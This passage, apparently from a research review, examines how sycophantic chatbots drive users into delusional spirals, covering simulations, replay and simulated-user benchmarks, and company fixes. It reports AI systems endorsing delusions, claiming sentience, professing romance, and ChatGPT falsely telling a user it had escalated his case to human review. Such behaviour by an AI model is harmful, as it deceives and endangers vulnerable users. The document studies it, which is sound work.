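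In one of their examples, the user starts out undecided about whether vaccines are safe. In each round the user says "safe" or "dangerous", with probabilities that match their current belief, and the chatbot then reports one of two news items. Vaccines are safe in this example, so each item has a 60% chance of pointing that way. If they were dangerous, the chance would be 40%. An impartial chatbot picks an item at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot gives whichever reply best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes something up if necessary.

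A user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial should multiply the odds by 1.5 (60 divided by 40) in favour of whichever claim a reply supports. If the odds start even, 12 more replies for "dangerous" than for "safe" will make the user over 99% certain of the falsehood. The researchers call this a catastrophic spiral. An impartial chatbot hardly ever produces one, because most of the news supports the truth. But a sycophantic chatbot responds to a chance remark that vaccines are dangerous by supporting it, which makes the user more likely to repeat it in the next round.

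Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from no sycophantic replies to only sycophantic ones. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users ended in a catastrophic spiral, and which users did so depended on the opinion they happened to voice first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented news at random also misled some users, but fewer at every level, so the agreement did harm beyond that of the falsehoods.

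They then tried two remedies, separately and together. One limited the chatbot to true news items, though it could still choose which to report. The other warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so the user tried to judge how far to trust it.

| Chatbot and user | Share of sycophantic replies at which spirals exceeded the impartial level |
|---|---|
| Can invent news, user unaware | 10% and above |
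| Only true news, user unaware | 10% and above, but less often overall |
| Can invent news, user warned | 10% to 50%, and much less often overall |
| Only true news, user warned | 20% and above, but less often than for unaware users |

Both remedies helped, but neither solved the problem completely. A truthful chatbot can still mislead by reporting only the facts that suit the user, as GPT-4o did in experiments by Costello and colleagues.

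The warning worked best against the most sycophantic chatbots, because constant agreement is easy to spot. At moderate levels of sycophancy, enough replies were honest that the user kept listening, but the user couldn't tell which ones they were. True but selective replies were even harder to detect, so a warned user was at greater risk from a chatbot that gave them than from one that made things up. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect that ChatGPT was being sycophantic, but Chandra and colleagues note that both kept spiralling.

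The simulation is a proof of concept. It involves a single yes-or-no question and a user with no other source of information, and it leaves out sleep, loneliness and mania. The researchers chose the probabilities more or less arbitrarily. The simulation shows that a spiral does not require bad reasoning, which might make someone less ashamed of having been in one. But it can't measure how much bad reasoning contributes to real cases.

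An experiment with people supports the same conclusion. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people in such tasks guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Participants told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, saw another sequence that fit the true rule, and guessed again, for three rounds.

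When the new sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when GPT-5.1 chose them without special instructions on how to choose. Results were similar with a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses (8.4%), and the two chatbots raised people's confidence by similar amounts. Someone who guesses "increases by two" and then sees 8-10-12 feels more certain, even though the sequence also fits "even numbers" and so can't show which rule is right.

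When the chatbot picked sequences to contradict the person's guess, 14.1% of people found the rule, which was not significantly better than with confirming sequences. In this task, an assistant that deliberately contradicted people helped them less than one that showed them a random sample regardless of their guesses. Part of this gap may have arisen because more people in the random group dropped out before the end. A five-minute number game also involves none of the attachment or sacrifice of a real spiral.

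Based on the numbers in the vaccine simulation, honest evidence may also take a long time to undo a spiral. Suppose the chatbot becomes impartial just after the user passes 99% certainty in the falsehood. Six replies in ten will now support the truth and four in ten the falsehood, so it takes five replies on average to cancel one of the 12 misleading steps, and about 60 to bring the user back to even odds. A flattering chatbot could have produced that certainty in 12 replies. Chandra and colleagues did not simulate this reversal, and the calculation assumes that the user never learns why the earlier replies were so agreeable. A user who learned this would have reason to discount all of those replies at once.

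## Tests that place a model in the middle of a spiral

Chat logs show how a spiral continued, but not what another model would have written at the same point. Several teams have tested this by giving models conversations in which a chatbot had already endorsed a delusion, or by having models talk to a simulated user whose delusion was growing. Some models kept endorsing the delusion, while others stopped, apologised for what the chatbot had written earlier and urged the user to talk to someone.

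### Replayed transcripts and simulated users

In a replay, researchers cut off an existing conversation after one of the user's messages and ask a new model for the next reply. The model receives the earlier chatbot's messages as if it had written them. Every model responds to the same history, so the comparison is fair. But the test ends after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted or whether the model would have kept to its new position.

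In a simulation, a second language model plays the user and responds to the tested model's replies. The conversation can get better or worse, and the tested model's own replies build up in the context. The weakness is that a language model may play a deluded person badly.

Both designs have a problem as tests of mid-conversation recovery. In a replay, a cautious model has to retract statements it might never have made, which is probably easier than abandoning a position it tends to take. In a simulation, a cautious model rarely endorses the belief, so it has little to recover from.

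### Real transcripts, newer models

*DelusionEval* replays conversations from 18 people in the collection that Moore and colleagues analysed. It uses 589 stretches of up to about 20 messages in which the original chatbot had clearly shown one of 16 behaviours, most of them harmful. Each tested model wrote a new reply to every user message in a stretch, and GPT-5.1 judged whether each reply showed the same behaviour. In an earlier check, this method agreed with the majority of human raters about 78% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

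Four of the behaviours make up a "delusional" category: endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, claiming abilities the chatbot lacks, and taking up metaphysical themes. GPT-5.4 showed them in 15.6% of its replies and GPT-4o in 50.3%. The original chatbots had shown them in 86.2%, but that figure is high because the researchers deliberately chose stretches in which the chatbot had behaved badly. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, showed these behaviours much less often when the researchers ran it again.

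The 15.6% figure is also misleading about GPT-5.4, because most of it comes from metaphysical themes. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of the relevant replies. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour, and each column covers only the stretches of conversation chosen for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Explained away counter-evidence | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
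|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 22.4 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 5.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 1.0 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 4.4 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 6.9 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

The second column is encouraging, but some newer models still explain away counter-evidence. One user noticed that a remembered scene in a car had never happened, and wondered whether something outside reality had implanted the memory. Grok 4 replied that it had, and called the memory a lovingly made gift.

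GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, but it still expressed romantic interest in about a fifth of the replies tested for it. If a chatbot tells a user that their physics theory is wrong but also declares its love, the user has a reason to stay and argue.

Larger models were not reliably safer. One user reminded the chatbot of their promise to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model, replied that it has no feelings in the human sense. GPT-5.4 replied that the user had succeeded, and added, "That changes everything." Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering made no significant difference to its delusional replies. Qwen3.5, an open model whose reasoning the researchers could read, often justified a harmful reply in its reasoning by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play.

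GPT-5.4 did worse when it was given more of the same conversation. With 350 extra messages placed before the stretch, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. The test scores every reply in the stretch, so some of these failures may be replies to messages about something else, but that would not explain the increase. Each extra 100 messages also raised the share of delusional replies by about four percentage points. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot's earlier messages had shown the same behaviour. Mehta and colleagues traced much of a chatbot's persistence to its own earlier endorsements, but this result suggests that a long history has some further effect.

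These scores mostly measure harm, not whether a reply corrects the user's belief. A reply that changes the subject counts as a success in the first column of the table, although the user may remain just as convinced. The researchers also left out stored memory, which could make real products behave worse. To protect the participants, they replaced names with invented ones, some with odd professional titles, which may have helped the models detect that they were being tested.

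### When a longer history helps

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) found in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that the same conversation history can make one model worse and another better. In a long conversation with an early version of GPT-5, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, Lee thought he could edit reality, and the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped him keep a log of evidence.

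The team gave five models none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all 116, followed by a test message. Lee asked, for example, whether to stop his medication, cut off his family or hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion, and on protective ones, such as questioning it or pointing Lee towards help.

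GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast was risky from the start, at 1.65. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more protective over 50 turns, with GPT-5.2's protective score rising from 1.71 to 2.71 and Claude's from 1.96 to 2.79. The history gave both models more evidence that Lee was ill. For instance, GPT-5.2 reminded Lee that he had called it the only part of reality he was still certain of, and described this as a warning sign.

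This seems to conflict with *DelusionEval*, in which more history made GPT-5.4 worse. The tests' different starting points may explain why. Nicholls and colleagues compared some history with none, and a single message about a simulation could come from a novelist. The *DelusionEval* replies usually already had part of a troubling conversation as context, so extra messages may have added pressure to play along without adding much evidence of illness. Claude's results fit this explanation, since its protective score slipped to 2.47 when the history grew from 50 turns to 116. If this is right, a model needs some history to detect the problem, but its replies may get worse if the conversation goes on much longer.

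The two safer models recovered in different ways. Claude typically broke off with a phrase such as "I need to pause here" and wrote that it was not conscious and was not Anima. It then admitted that it had helped build the story and had failed Lee. It asked him to contact someone and made clear that it was not abandoning him. GPT-5.2 sometimes apologised for continuing the metaphors too long, but at other times it treated the earlier conversation as metaphor all along. Nicholls and colleagues think the second response could feel like gaslighting to a user who had taken every word literally. They consider an open admission the most credible way to change course, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested it on real users.

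Claude recovered only partly. With the full history in place, it warned Lee against recruiting followers but wrote that the log and their bond were real. In another reply, it directed him to outside help but called itself Anima again. ChatGPT had lapsed in the same way with Micky Small.

Lee asked GPT-5.2 for a letter explaining the simulation to his family. GPT-5.2 declined to present the simulation as true and instead drafted a letter in which he said that his thoughts had become frightening and that he didn't want to carry them alone. This was better than a flat refusal because, although a person in Lee's state might reject the draft, sending it would put him back in touch with people who could help.

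Gemini 3 Pro often tried to keep Lee safe without questioning his belief in the simulation. For example, it urged him to keep taking his mood stabilisers so that he could go on cataloguing glitches. When he described suicide as moving on to another form, it argued that destroying the body would cut his connection to the system. Nicholls and colleagues call this harm reduction within the frame. It is dangerous because the reason Gemini gives Lee to stay alive depends on its account of an imaginary world, and Lee could decide that Gemini had got the rules wrong.

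At the end, the researchers told each model that the conversation was a test and asked it to assess what had happened. Gemini wrote that it had "actively participated in, reinforced, and systematized the delusions". GPT-4o defended its conduct. Gemini's answer gives reason to doubt the value of a confession, because it shows that a model can describe the harm accurately when asked directly, after failing to act on it while the user was in danger. ChatGPT's confessions to Small and Allan Brooks also came only when they challenged it.

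The study has one invented user and mostly one reply from each model in each situation. When the researchers generated five more replies in two situations, the answers were mostly consistent. Lee's 116 turns are also few compared with the longest real conversation in Moore and colleagues' collection.

### Noticing a crisis and acting on it

A model can describe a user as unwell without suggesting that they spend less time with the chatbot. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imaginary month. The user starts out tired and worried about online tracking. By the third day he lies awake thinking about being watched, and by the second week he suspects that hidden algorithms are shaping the opinions of his friends, colleagues and family. Later, the AI becomes part of the delusion. The user's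 messages were fixed, but each model's own replies stayed in the conversation.

Four psychology students rated each reply on how far the model had come to treat the messages as signs of illness. They also rated its emotional support from 1 (absent) to 3 (frequent). A separate check recorded whether the model advised the user to limit or stop talking to chatbots.

| Model | First day it raised possible illness | Days it advised stepping away | Emotional support, once it consistently treated the user as ill |
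|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 | 2.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 | too few days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | never | 0 | none |

Sterna and colleagues describe four ways the models' responses developed. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the user as ill almost at once and told him to step away. Both versions of GPT-5.1 eventually recognised the crisis but kept offering to help him themselves, and never suggested a break from the chatbot. A middle group, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed course only in the last ten days or so, and most of these models wavered afterwards. Four models never raised the possibility of illness. They gave the user more emotional support and fewer facts as he deteriorated, so he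 may have found their replies kinder even though they were becoming less useful.

Only Claude Opus 4.5 combined frequent support with repeated advice to step away. This combination matters for isolated people, who lose their only listener if the model coldly tells them to leave, but have a reason to stay if it is warm and never suggests stepping away. The evidence for this difference between models is thin, because the raters often disagreed about emotional support (an agreement score of 0.35, where 1 is perfect) and each model had only one conversation.

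The researchers call Haiku's response premature because it left little time to explain what might be happening or to build the user's motivation to seek help. But Haiku was right about the user in their script, who did become psychotic. A man who is only worried about targeted advertising might send the same first three messages, and he would have good reason to be annoyed by Haiku's response. The test doesn't include a user like him, so it can't show how many false alarms a model as quick as Haiku would raise.

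One model, Claude Opus 4.1, ended the conversation on day 30 instead of replying. It used a feature that Anthropic added for the model's welfare rather than the user's. It is unknown whether an abrupt ending would protect someone in that state or leave them feeling abandoned.

### Why checking for distress was not enough

If models recognise trouble and still don't act, an extra instruction might help. For *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina and colleagues generated 4,200 conversations between six models and 30 simulated users based on 40 reported cases. Each conversation lasted 16 turns and moved from small talk to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. Each user had two versions with the same distress, only one of which had a delusion, so comparing the replies shows the delusion's effect. The main safety scores came from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier test with shorter scripted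 conversations.

When the user had a delusion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed it in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. The delusion also made some models less likely to help. In the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B directed distressed users to outside support at least once in 66% of ordinary conversations, but in only 22% of the matched conversations with a delusion.

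Haiku's result seems better than its result in *DelusionEval*, where it endorsed delusions in 11.9% of the relevant replies. The two tests measure endorsement differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But we would expect this gap if Haiku is more likely to endorse delusions after a history full of another chatbot's endorsements than in a conversation it has kept accurate from the start.

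The weaker models failed even though they recognized the distress. When the researchers asked them to rate it, they called it moderate in at least 88% of the last four turns, with or without a delusion. In the delusional conversations, the longer a model had gone along with the user's premises without a break, the less likely it was to direct the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). In ordinary distress, the association was slight and in the opposite direction.

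In conversations involving a delusion, 73% to 81% of the open models' replies that validated the user's feelings also endorsed the belief or enabled harm. GPT-5.5 came closest to validating feelings without endorsing the belief. Haiku was about as safe but more dismissive, though the human raters agreed only weakly about dismissiveness.

The researchers then tried seven ways of prompting the four open models. In one, the model assessed the user's distress before writing each reply. This cut the odds of enabling harm by 64% when the user was in ordinary distress, but by only about 3% when the user had a delusion. The prompt drew attention to distress, which the models could already detect, but did not address the premises they had accepted. Within those premises, a harmful act could seem meaningful.

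In another version, the model first judged whether the user held a delusional belief and then wrote itself a recommendation for how to reply. The system added both to the prompt for the reply the user would see. Only this method significantly reduced endorsement of the delusion. It also made the models more likely to direct users to help, though the increase was not clearly larger for users with delusions than for others. Judging the belief without writing a recommendation had no clear effect on endorsement, and writing a recommendation without judging the belief did not make the models more likely to direct users to help.

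The weak point is judging whether a message contains a delusion. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the messages that did, while Llama-3.1-8B found delusions in 62% of the messages from people who were only distressed. A product built on Llama-3.1-8B would treat many distressed people as deluded when they are not.

Another instruction, to summarise the conversation before answering, backfired by making the models less likely to direct users to help. The researchers suspect that writing the summary led the models to restate the delusion. A stored memory that records a user's "discovery" as a fact might have a similar effect, although the experiment did not test memory.

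In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) trained a separate program to score text from 0 to 1 for how delusional it sounded, so the chatbot didn't have to judge this itself. They then built simulated users from the old posts of 1,166 people who wrote often in Reddit communities about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences. In 34-turn conversations with GPT-5, these users' scores rose by about 0.02 a turn, while the scores of users built from people who posted about subjects like cooking or engineering fell slightly. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the user's latest score before each reply, the first group's scores instead fell at about the same rate. The same reversal occurred with two smaller open models.

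The method needs no retraining, but the result may reflect the topic of conversation more than the user's belief. The program learned to distinguish posts in those communities from posts about everyday subjects, so a chatbot that steered a frightened user towards dinner plans would lower the score even if the user remained just as convinced. Some of the communities also concern daydreaming or feelings of unreality, which are not delusions. GPT-5-nano, which imitated each person from five posts, may also be much easier to divert than the person was.

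Both teams applied their instructions from early in the conversation, before the chatbot had spent weeks endorsing the user's beliefs, so their results are evidence about preventing a spiral. An instruction that works at turn 5 could fail at turn 500. Researchers could use the replay design to test this with little effort, by adding the same instruction to the histories in *DelusionEval* and seeing whether the next reply changes.

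### How long a score stays true

The independent developer Sam Paech created Spiral-Bench, an early automated test of this kind. Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, plays a suggestible user who talks to the tested model for 20 turns. The conversations start from 30 openings, on topics ranging from theories of consciousness to mania. GPT-5 then marks each of the tested model's replies for behaviours such as pushing back, flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion.

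Spiral-Bench, like most such tests, reaches models through an API, the interface that programmers use, whereas ordinary users type into a website or app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 of Spiral-Bench's openings on two ChatGPT models, both through the API and on the website, where research assistants pasted in Kimi K2's messages by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less and behaved somewhat worse on the website. A score from the API can therefore make a product look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

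The date of testing made an even bigger difference. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour when tested through the API. In October, the model available under the same name through the same API showed far more helpful than harmful behaviour. OpenAI had evidently changed something in between.

The averages also don't show when the models offered help. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside support about equally often. But GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, which is what someone sinking deeper into a delusion needs.

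Kirgis and colleagues ran only 56 conversations, and their two human graders agreed only moderately. But a reversal within two months is a strong reason to treat every score here as applying to a model at a particular date. The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have all released newer models.

### No real user answers back

All of these tests score the model's words, and none shows whether a person in a spiral would believe a correction, resent it or close the chat. In Sterna and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the scripted user on 28 days that he should step away, and each time he came back with the next line of the script. Kirgis and colleagues' simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and finally at the hospital, while still chatting to GPT-5. GPT-5 responded warmly and did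 not question the story.

A real user can also take the reply to another chatbot. Suppose Claude admits its part in a delusion, explains why it was wrong and asks the user to ring a friend. Human raters would score that reply highly. The tests would record the same success whether the user then rang the friend or pasted the apology into a more agreeable chatbot and asked who had forced Claude to write it.

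## What happened when companies changed their assistants

Tests with scripted users can't show whether a better reply helps anyone, but companies have repeatedly changed the assistants that hundreds of millions of real people use. Each change could have shown what happens to a person's belief when the chatbot stops agreeing with it. So far the companies have mostly reported how the replies changed, rather than whether users' beliefs did.

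### What Brooks met when he reported his spiral

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read all of Allan Brooks's transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) begins just after Brooks had stopped believing. Brooks wrote that someone needed to report the conversation to OpenAI immediately, and ChatGPT replied that it was escalating it for review. When he asked whether that was true, ChatGPT said that it had manually triggered a critical flag and that his distress had also triggered one automatically. A few hours later he asked for an update, and ChatGPT wrote that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

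None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review and cannot see whether automatic systems have flagged a chat. Adler found the claims so convincing that he wondered if ChatGPT had gained the ability since he left the company (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Brooks, who had never worked there, had little way of knowing they were false.

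He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, who replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and managing what it remembered. When he answered that his message was a serious report of psychological harm, they sent a general message about chatbot errors and suggested giving bad replies a thumbs-down. He tried a third time and included files of excerpts, but got no better result.

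ChatGPT had just admitted that its earlier claims were false when it invented new ones in the same conversation, which gave Brooks reason to doubt the admission too. Someone who believes a human reviewer is on the way may also put off looking for help elsewhere. Nobody can say how much the wait harmed Brooks, but he had suicidal thoughts after his belief collapsed, and OpenAI's staff were treating his case as a question about settings.

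OpenAI had the means to notice the problem sooner. Adler reports that the company's own safety classifiers, programs that label text automatically, repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He told Nolan that these tools could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's replies to people in distress.

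### OpenAI's work with clinicians

In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", as Frank Landymore reported for Futurism. On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from 15 August. The October update may explain why Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-5 much safer that month than in August.

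More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the wider effort. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated the model's. OpenAI turned its definitions of good and bad replies into detailed guides, which it used to train and score the model. The table gives the published results.

| Subject of the conversation | Fall in faulty replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies, as judged by clinicians | Score on OpenAI's automated test, before and after |
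|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5, so the three improvements aren't quite the same measure. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies. A blog post, *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, suggests that the jump from 27% to 92% may have come from training too closely to the test. That is plausible because the same guides shaped both the training and the scoring.

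The post's more important point is that fewer bad replies do not necessarily mean fewer bad outcomes. The better reply may arrive after much of the damage is done, and some users would have become ill anyway. OpenAI reports more than 95% reliability in long conversations, which matter most for someone already in a spiral, but that figure covers suicide and self-harm. The company gave no equivalent figure for delusions.

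OpenAI also published an example of how it wants ChatGPT to respond. After many earlier messages, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear and says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It suggests calming exercises and contacting a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. The response is a fair attempt at non-collusive empathy until the end, when it urges the user to keep talking and asks what feels most frightening. Sterna and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 never advised their simulated user to take a break from chatbots, and this example suggests that OpenAI saw nothing wrong with that.

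### Reminders, switches and trusted contacts

ChatGPT also began to show users in long sessions reminders to take a break. OpenAI announced the reminders without saying how many people stopped, or for how long. Chad Nicholls, who talked to ChatGPT through a headset for much of a 20-hour day, might not have seen a message on a screen.

A more ambitious change was to switch models partway through a conversation. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* described a plan to move conversations that showed signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI said it chose these models because they follow safety guidelines more consistently. By October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company was sending many of these conversations to the faster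 GPT-5 Instant so that help came sooner.

Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that the switch applied to single messages and was temporary. The switch is the closest a real product has come to having a second model attempt a recovery mid-conversation. The second model did not write the earlier endorsements, although it presumably reads them. But if the first model handles the next message, it continues a conversation in which nearly every reply endorses the belief. One accurate reply still leaves a relapse more likely than not, according to the estimates drawn from Mehta and colleagues.

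The switch could also feed the belief. Turley wrote that ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked, so a user who didn't ask might notice only that the replies had gone from warm to cautious. Someone who thinks OpenAI is suppressing a conscious AI could easily take that as proof. Turley was responding to strong reactions to the switching from GPT-4o users. OpenAI has published no figures on whether the switching made anyone less convinced.

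In May 2026 the company introduced something like the human review that ChatGPT had falsely promised Brooks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name one person, who has a week to accept. If automatic systems detect serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and asks them to check in. The message doesn't include any of the chat.

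This feature might have helped Brooks in the days after his belief collapsed, if he had signed up and told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. It would not have helped in the three weeks before, because he was talking about saving the world, not about suicide. A relative of someone in that state needs to hear about sleepless nights and letters to government agencies, which the feature does not cover.

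A week later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that the model can read in later chats. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, the notes and related training increased safe replies by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, it is hard to know how often the replies were safe afterward. The notes don't cover delusions either.

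Extending the notes to delusions would make some sense, since stored memory can carry a false belief from one chat to the next, and a note could carry a warning with it. The notes would need careful wording, because one that restated the delusion could make replies worse, as the summaries in Aquilina and colleagues' experiment may have done.

### What OpenAI's rules say about false beliefs

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance on delusions and mania, telling models to acknowledge feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. It also added a section on users' real-world ties, which warns against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. This section has "root" authority, so neither users nor the developers who build on the models can switch it off. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the models in use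 "do not yet fully reflect" its guidance.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

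These values can conflict when a user is wrong about something that matters to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on this, which warns against optimising for immediate approval, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. It can point out, for example, that they may regret sending an angry email, but it should not act as though they had already made the decision it predicts.

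The passage seems about right for a man about to send his physics theory to a university. ChatGPT would tell him what is wrong with the theory, ask whether he wants to wait a day, and leave the decision to him. The passage helps less if he is manic and has not slept for days. Shah and Morrin's team could examine their patient before restricting his use of ChatGPT, but ChatGPT usually has only the man's messages to go on. This is one of the difficult cases, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about such cases.

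Another new subsection explains how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. After weeks of a spiral, those memories may be mostly about the belief. A model that infers the man's intentions from them will correctly conclude that he wants to publish.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic addressed the memory problem more directly when it gave Claude a memory in October 2025. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes the instructions, which tell Claude never to apply memories that "discourage honest feedback, critical thinking, or constructive criticism". So if a user once asked Claude to stop doubting their theory, Claude should still raise doubts in the next chat.

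In 2025 Anthropic also added a passage on delusions to Claude's published standing instructions. If Claude notices possible signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of touch with reality, it should avoid reinforcing the beliefs and share its concern openly, without sugar-coating it or talking down to the person. It can then suggest a professional or someone the person trusts. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 treats autonomy much as OpenAI's rules do. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's decisions and to support the kinds of reliance they would endorse on reflection. Mowshowitz sees a difference in method, in that OpenAI writes rules for actions while Anthropic describes a character.

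Anthropic's memory instructions drew complaints. They told Claude to prevent emotional attachment and to watch for signs of dependency, such as a user saying "talking to you helps". *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* argues that people with a real problem would rarely say this, so the rule mostly makes Claude colder toward everyone else. The post recommends using a separate classifier instead, so that the main conversation can stay natural. Anyone who builds one should also decide who acts on its warnings, given what happened in Brooks's case.

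The post also objects to reminders that Anthropic inserted into the text Claude reads during long chats, on the grounds that they damage trust. Of all these measures, the reminders are the closest to an instruction that takes effect in the middle of a spiral. Nearly all experiments with added instructions have begun near the start of a conversation, so data from Claude's long chats would be valuable. Anthropic's page about protecting users' well-being again describes the assistant's behaviour, covering how Anthropic trains and instructs Claude to respond to suicidal thoughts and how it has reduced sycophancy.

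Since August 2025, some Claude models have also been able to end a conversation. Anthropic introduced this feature for persistently abusive chats, out of concern for the model's welfare, and told Claude not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can open a new chat immediately, so the feature does little to separate anyone from Claude.

The best-known evidence about Google's Gemini outside the laboratory is an allegation in a lawsuit. The Pulitzer Center reports that the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google in February 2026, claiming that Gemini drew his son into an elaborate delusional world and coached him through suicide. But Brooks credits Gemini with helping him out of his spiral. Two cases can't show whether Gemini is safe, or whether any change by Google has made it safer.

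### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and cut most users off from GPT-4o. People attached to the older model had not chosen this separation, and no doctor had arranged it. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI soon made the model available again. According to OpenAI (2026), some paying users had said they needed more time and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The company retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the decision on 29 January.

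OpenAI noted that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but the service had more than 900 million weekly users, so that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Jonathan Small, 2026) reports that over 21,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry.

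Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 English-language posts about the first withdrawal, made by 381 X accounts over nine days. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that users grieved much as people grieve for a dead friend. The posts came from a protest campaign, so they overrepresent the most upset users, and nine days is too short to show whether the grief passed. The posts are also weak evidence about false beliefs, since someone can miss GPT-4o badly while knowing that it was software.

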